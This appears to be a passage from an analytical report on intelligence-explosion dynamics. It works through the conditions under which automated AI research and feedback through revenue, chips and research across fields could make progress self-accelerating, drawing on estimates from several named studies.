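Cunningham and colleagues trace two routes from *A* to *I*. On the direct route, past progress changes how hard the next improvement is to find. Call the percentage change in *I* from this route *s*. The other route passes through AI capabilities and has three links:

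- A 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capabilities by *c*%.
- A 1% rise in capabilities raises research effort by *b*%.
- A 1% rise in research effort raises *I* by *a*%.

The strength of this second route is the product of its links, and the two routes add up. Progress accelerates with no growth in outside inputs if

*s* + *abc* > 1

As long as *s* is below 1, this is the same as

[*a* / (1 − *s*)] × *b* × *c* > 1

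The term in square brackets is the return to research, which is how much algorithms eventually improve for each 1% increase in research effort. It corresponds to λ/β in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

Suppose *s* and *a* are both 0.5, so the return to research is 1. If *b* × *c* is 0.6, the total is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and progress slows unless developers keep adding people and chips. If *b* × *c* is 1.4, the total is 1.2, and progress speeds up by itself.

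### How close AI research is to the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. At that return, progress slows unless research effort doubles each time efficiency doubles.

They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI. To meet the condition, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point in logarithmic terms. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

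The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering tasks. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and that the effect on research as a whole was smaller than the effect on their own tasks. The comparison is also inexact because the engineers were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

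METR's November report on Anthropic has later figures to check against. Employees' estimates of how much AI multiplies their productivity doubled within a few months, to about 12. At the 29 points a year shown on METR's chart, Anthropic's own index rises 7 to 10 points in three or four months, so the estimates again rose by only 7% to 10% per point.

The other check relies less on employees' opinions. Ajeya Cotra used METR's estimate to infer that research labor had become about ten times as productive. In her formula, that raises total research effort 3.2-fold. If this happened over a year in which the index rose by 29 points, research effort grew about 4% per point.

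So AI's effect on research has grown a great deal, but its effect per point doesn't clearly seem to have grown, because the models themselves improved so fast. However, these are averages, and the condition depends on what the next point will add, which could be much more if the next model takes over a step that still delays everything else. Chan, Winter and colleagues wrote in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) that gains from newer systems were probably approaching the threshold, but they cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it isn't separate evidence.

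The threshold is uncertain too:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× | 3× | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3× | 5× | 0.7 | 23% |
| 10× | 5× | 1.4 | 11% |

With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress, the threshold could be as low as 7%, and AI research might already have crossed it. But tenfold progress is hard to reconcile with the rest of this calibration, because the ECI frontier rises by 14 points a year, which corresponds to only 8.6-fold growth in effective compute from chips and algorithms together. Research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold since developers began running large numbers of coding agents, which would raise the threshold. On balance, AI research is probably below the threshold, but not far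 below it.

### Loops through revenue, chips and data

Better AI also brings in money. A developer can spend the money on larger training runs, more training data, or more chips for research, and all of these lead to better AI. Chips that it buys this way are part of the loop instead of an outside input. Cunningham and colleagues show that the condition then becomes

core loop + loops through training chips and data + loops through research chips > 1

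At 9% per ECI point, the core loop is worth about 0.6. The other loops are harder to estimate, but AI companies' revenue gives a rough idea. Revenue has grown about threefold a year while the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year. If better models caused all of this growth, each point raised revenue by about 8%, and the loop through training chips is worth about 0.5. The total would then be about 1.1, even without the other economic loops. If better models caused only half of the growth, the total would be about 0.85.

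This calculation assumes that 1% more revenue leads to 1% more spending on new chips. In practice, investors still pay for much of the spending, so chip purchases can run ahead of revenue or stop when investors lose confidence. A new data center also usually takes more than a year to build, so the loop could strengthen a takeoff that lasts several years but would add little within twelve months.

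### Research fields that speed one another up

Loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. Suppose a 1% advance in software makes further software progress 0.7% faster, and hardware works the same way. Each field would slow down if it were alone. Now suppose a 1% advance in either field also makes progress in the other 0.4% faster. When both advance by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, and both accelerate. The figures are invented, but this is the main idea of a model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

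The model covers research across the whole economy. It assumes that ideas become harder to find, that research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive (the technological loop), and that higher output pays for more research (the economic loop). Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two loops together more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

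Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. The simulation reached a singularity within six years, meaning its equations gave infinite output. Hard-to-automate tasks did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

A real economy would run into physical limits before then. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which is the step most in doubt. Its more useful result is how little automation the other sectors needed. If that result is right, AI that automates software research wouldn't have to transform the rest of the economy before growth there began to accelerate.

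Separate companies can strengthen one another in a similar way. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements that developers share can make the whole field self-amplifying even if no single developer is. A laboratory's method could therefore contribute more to takeoff if published than if kept secret.

### How a joint release could change the loop

A jump in an input doesn't necessarily strengthen the loop. Three times the computing power would add about 7 ECI points. At 4% to 9% per point, that would make research 1.3 to 1.9 times as productive without using up any easy ideas. A sudden fivefold improvement in algorithms would add about 10 points, but in this kind of model it would also bring researchers to the harder ideas sooner. Below the threshold, the harder ideas would slow research more than the added points would speed it up, so later algorithmic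 progress would slow down. A new architecture might be an exception if it opened up many new ideas.

A release has to strengthen one of the links to push the total above 1. For example, agents that learn from experience might get more research done for each gain in general ability. More chips could strengthen the same link by giving the agents enough computing power.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* contains a formula that shows how much two such changes can help each other. Research consists of many necessary tasks, and AI can do a share α of them. Human researchers supply an amount of labor *L*, and AI could supply an amount *X*:

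effort = [α<sup>1/σ</sup> *X*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − α)<sup>1/σ</sup> *L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less work on another. The paper's calibration uses 0.61, which means that it can't do so easily. The formula applies as long as AI has more labor available for each of its tasks than people have for each of theirs. With *L* set to 1 and invented values for the rest, it gives:

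| Change | AI labor | Share of tasks AI can do | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50% | 4.3 |
| Three times the chips | 30 | 50% | 5.0 |
| AI can do more kinds of task | 10 | 80% | 9.9 |
| Both | 30 | 80% | 19.4 |

More chips alone raise research effort 1.2-fold, and wider AI abilities alone raise it 2.3-fold. Together they raise it 4.5-fold, compared with 2.7-fold if the gains multiplied. The extra chips are much more useful once AI can do 80% of the tasks, because while people still have to do half of them, most of the extra AI labor is wasted waiting for people. The formula leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

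In the model, the acceleration lasts only if AI keeps learning to do more tasks and keeps becoming more efficient. Otherwise, either the tasks still left to humans hold research back, or a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. The paper estimates a return of 3.45 from growing capability and 1.07 from growing efficiency, and both have to exceed 1. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of its simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

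Developers could also cross the threshold and then fall back below it. Suppose algorithmic efficiency initially takes eight months to double, and a joint release raises the earlier example's total to 1.2. Each doubling then takes 13% less time than the one before. If this continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into just over five years.

Now suppose that after four doublings the agents have outgrown the new chips and the total drops to 0.8. The doubling time, which has fallen to 4.6 months, rises back to eight months over the next four doublings. All eight doublings take about 49 months, compared with 64 at a constant pace, so this temporary spurt would save 15 months, slightly less than the simple 30-fold jump. Early on, though, it would look the same as the start of an endless acceleration.

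### Three types of intelligence explosion

A release of the four inputs would supply only some of what a long acceleration needs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates three cases by the work that AI has to automate:

| Type | Work that AI automates | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months to train a model | About 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> |
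| AI-technology | AI research and chip research | Many months to put new designs into production | About 75% | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Full-stack | All of that, plus the physical work of making chips | Years to build factories | About 90% | 10<sup>23</sup> |

The probabilities are rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They apply only after AI has automated the work in question.

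A software explosion depends more on automated AI research than on the other three inputs. Better environments and architectures would help start it, and the automated researchers would then produce more of both. It could happen without new data centers, although a developer with more chips could run more automated researchers from the beginning.

The data centers due in 2027 and 2028 would not start either of the other two types of explosion, because people design their chips and build the sites. An AI-technology explosion requires AI to do the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. A full-stack explosion also requires robots that can mine materials and build factories. A joint release could lead to either one later.

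Forethought describes three ways the loops might follow one another. In the gradual case, software and chip research aren't enough to accelerate progress, which starts at about its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots build more factories. In the bumpy case, a software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, and the slower loops take over later. At twelvefold growth a year, three orders of magnitude equal 2.8 years of normal progress, twice as much as the 30-fold jump. In the rapid case, software improves by at least six orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

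### What could slow the loop down

Developers need about three months to train a leading model, according to Forethought, and their longest runs may soon take nine months. Better algorithms can shorten training. With a hundredfold gain in efficiency, a developer could train an equally good model in less than a day, instead of using the whole gain to train a better one in 90 days. It could also choose a nine-day run with ten times the effective compute of the old one. Shorter runs therefore use up some of the gain, which slows the loop but doesn't stop it.

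A developer can also improve a finished model. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that selected improvements of this kind were worth 5 to 30 times more effective compute, and thinks developers could introduce and test some of them in a day. It isn't clear how many such improvements remain. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how strongly training time would limit an acceleration.

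Software may also have less room to improve than the table suggests. The figure of 10<sup>12</sup> assumes that the first AI to match top human experts needs 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, about 100,000 times as many as a human needs to learn. It then multiplies that 100,000 by ten million, a very uncertain estimate of how much more efficiently than the brain software could learn. Individual parts of the process can reach their limits much sooner. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, better programming can at most double its speed.

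AI may also improve mainly at AI research. An agent can change training code and soon measure the result, but an advance in biology may have to wait for a slow laboratory experiment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help in the wider economy. In the example above, the total for algorithms was 1.2. If each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect of further algorithmic gains on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is only 0.9, so their growth slows even while algorithmic progress accelerates.

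Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. That narrowness would be a major obstacle to takeoff by Davidson's measure, which ends only when AI could do all cognitive tasks. Releasing training environments in many fields could weaken this obstacle, and so could continual learning, because a model could then pick up skills from the work itself.

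Slow deployment affects some loops much more than others. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over three years, which is evidence that the loop through the wider economy is weak. But developers can use a new model in their own research before anyone else has access to it, so slow adoption by customers would delay revenue without stopping the core loop.

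### Before, during and after automation

The same joint release would have different effects at different stages of automation. While people do most of the research, it would act much like the simple jump at the start of this section. It would bring automated research forward by up to 1.4 years, and the extra chips would speed up the work somewhat. But the total would stay well below 1, and the extra speed would fade unless developers kept adding inputs.

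A release during automation could shorten takeoff more, because it would both reduce the remaining distance and raise the pace of progress. In the earlier table, more chips and wider abilities together raised research effort 4.5-fold. Even if the pace only doubled as a result, the 2.3 years left after a 30-fold jump would shrink to 1.2. If both gains came just before the 20% mark, the faster pace alone would shorten takeoff from 3.7 years to 1.9.

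Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. This makes *b* × *c* about 1, so acceleration depends only on the return to research. Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Cunningham and colleagues' figure is 1. These estimates favor acceleration, but they are close to the threshold, and the studies share some authors.

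Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. At that speed, a 30-fold jump would save only about seven weeks, compared with 1.4 years before automation.

Extra chips would still speed up progress after automation. Tripling them would triple both the number of automated researchers and the computing power for their experiments. Progress would speed up less than threefold if the researchers duplicated one another's work. If doubling research effort made progress only 1.4 times as fast, for example, tripling the chips would make it 1.7 times as fast. A data center that opened at this stage would therefore have little effect on the date of full automation, but could considerably shorten the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.
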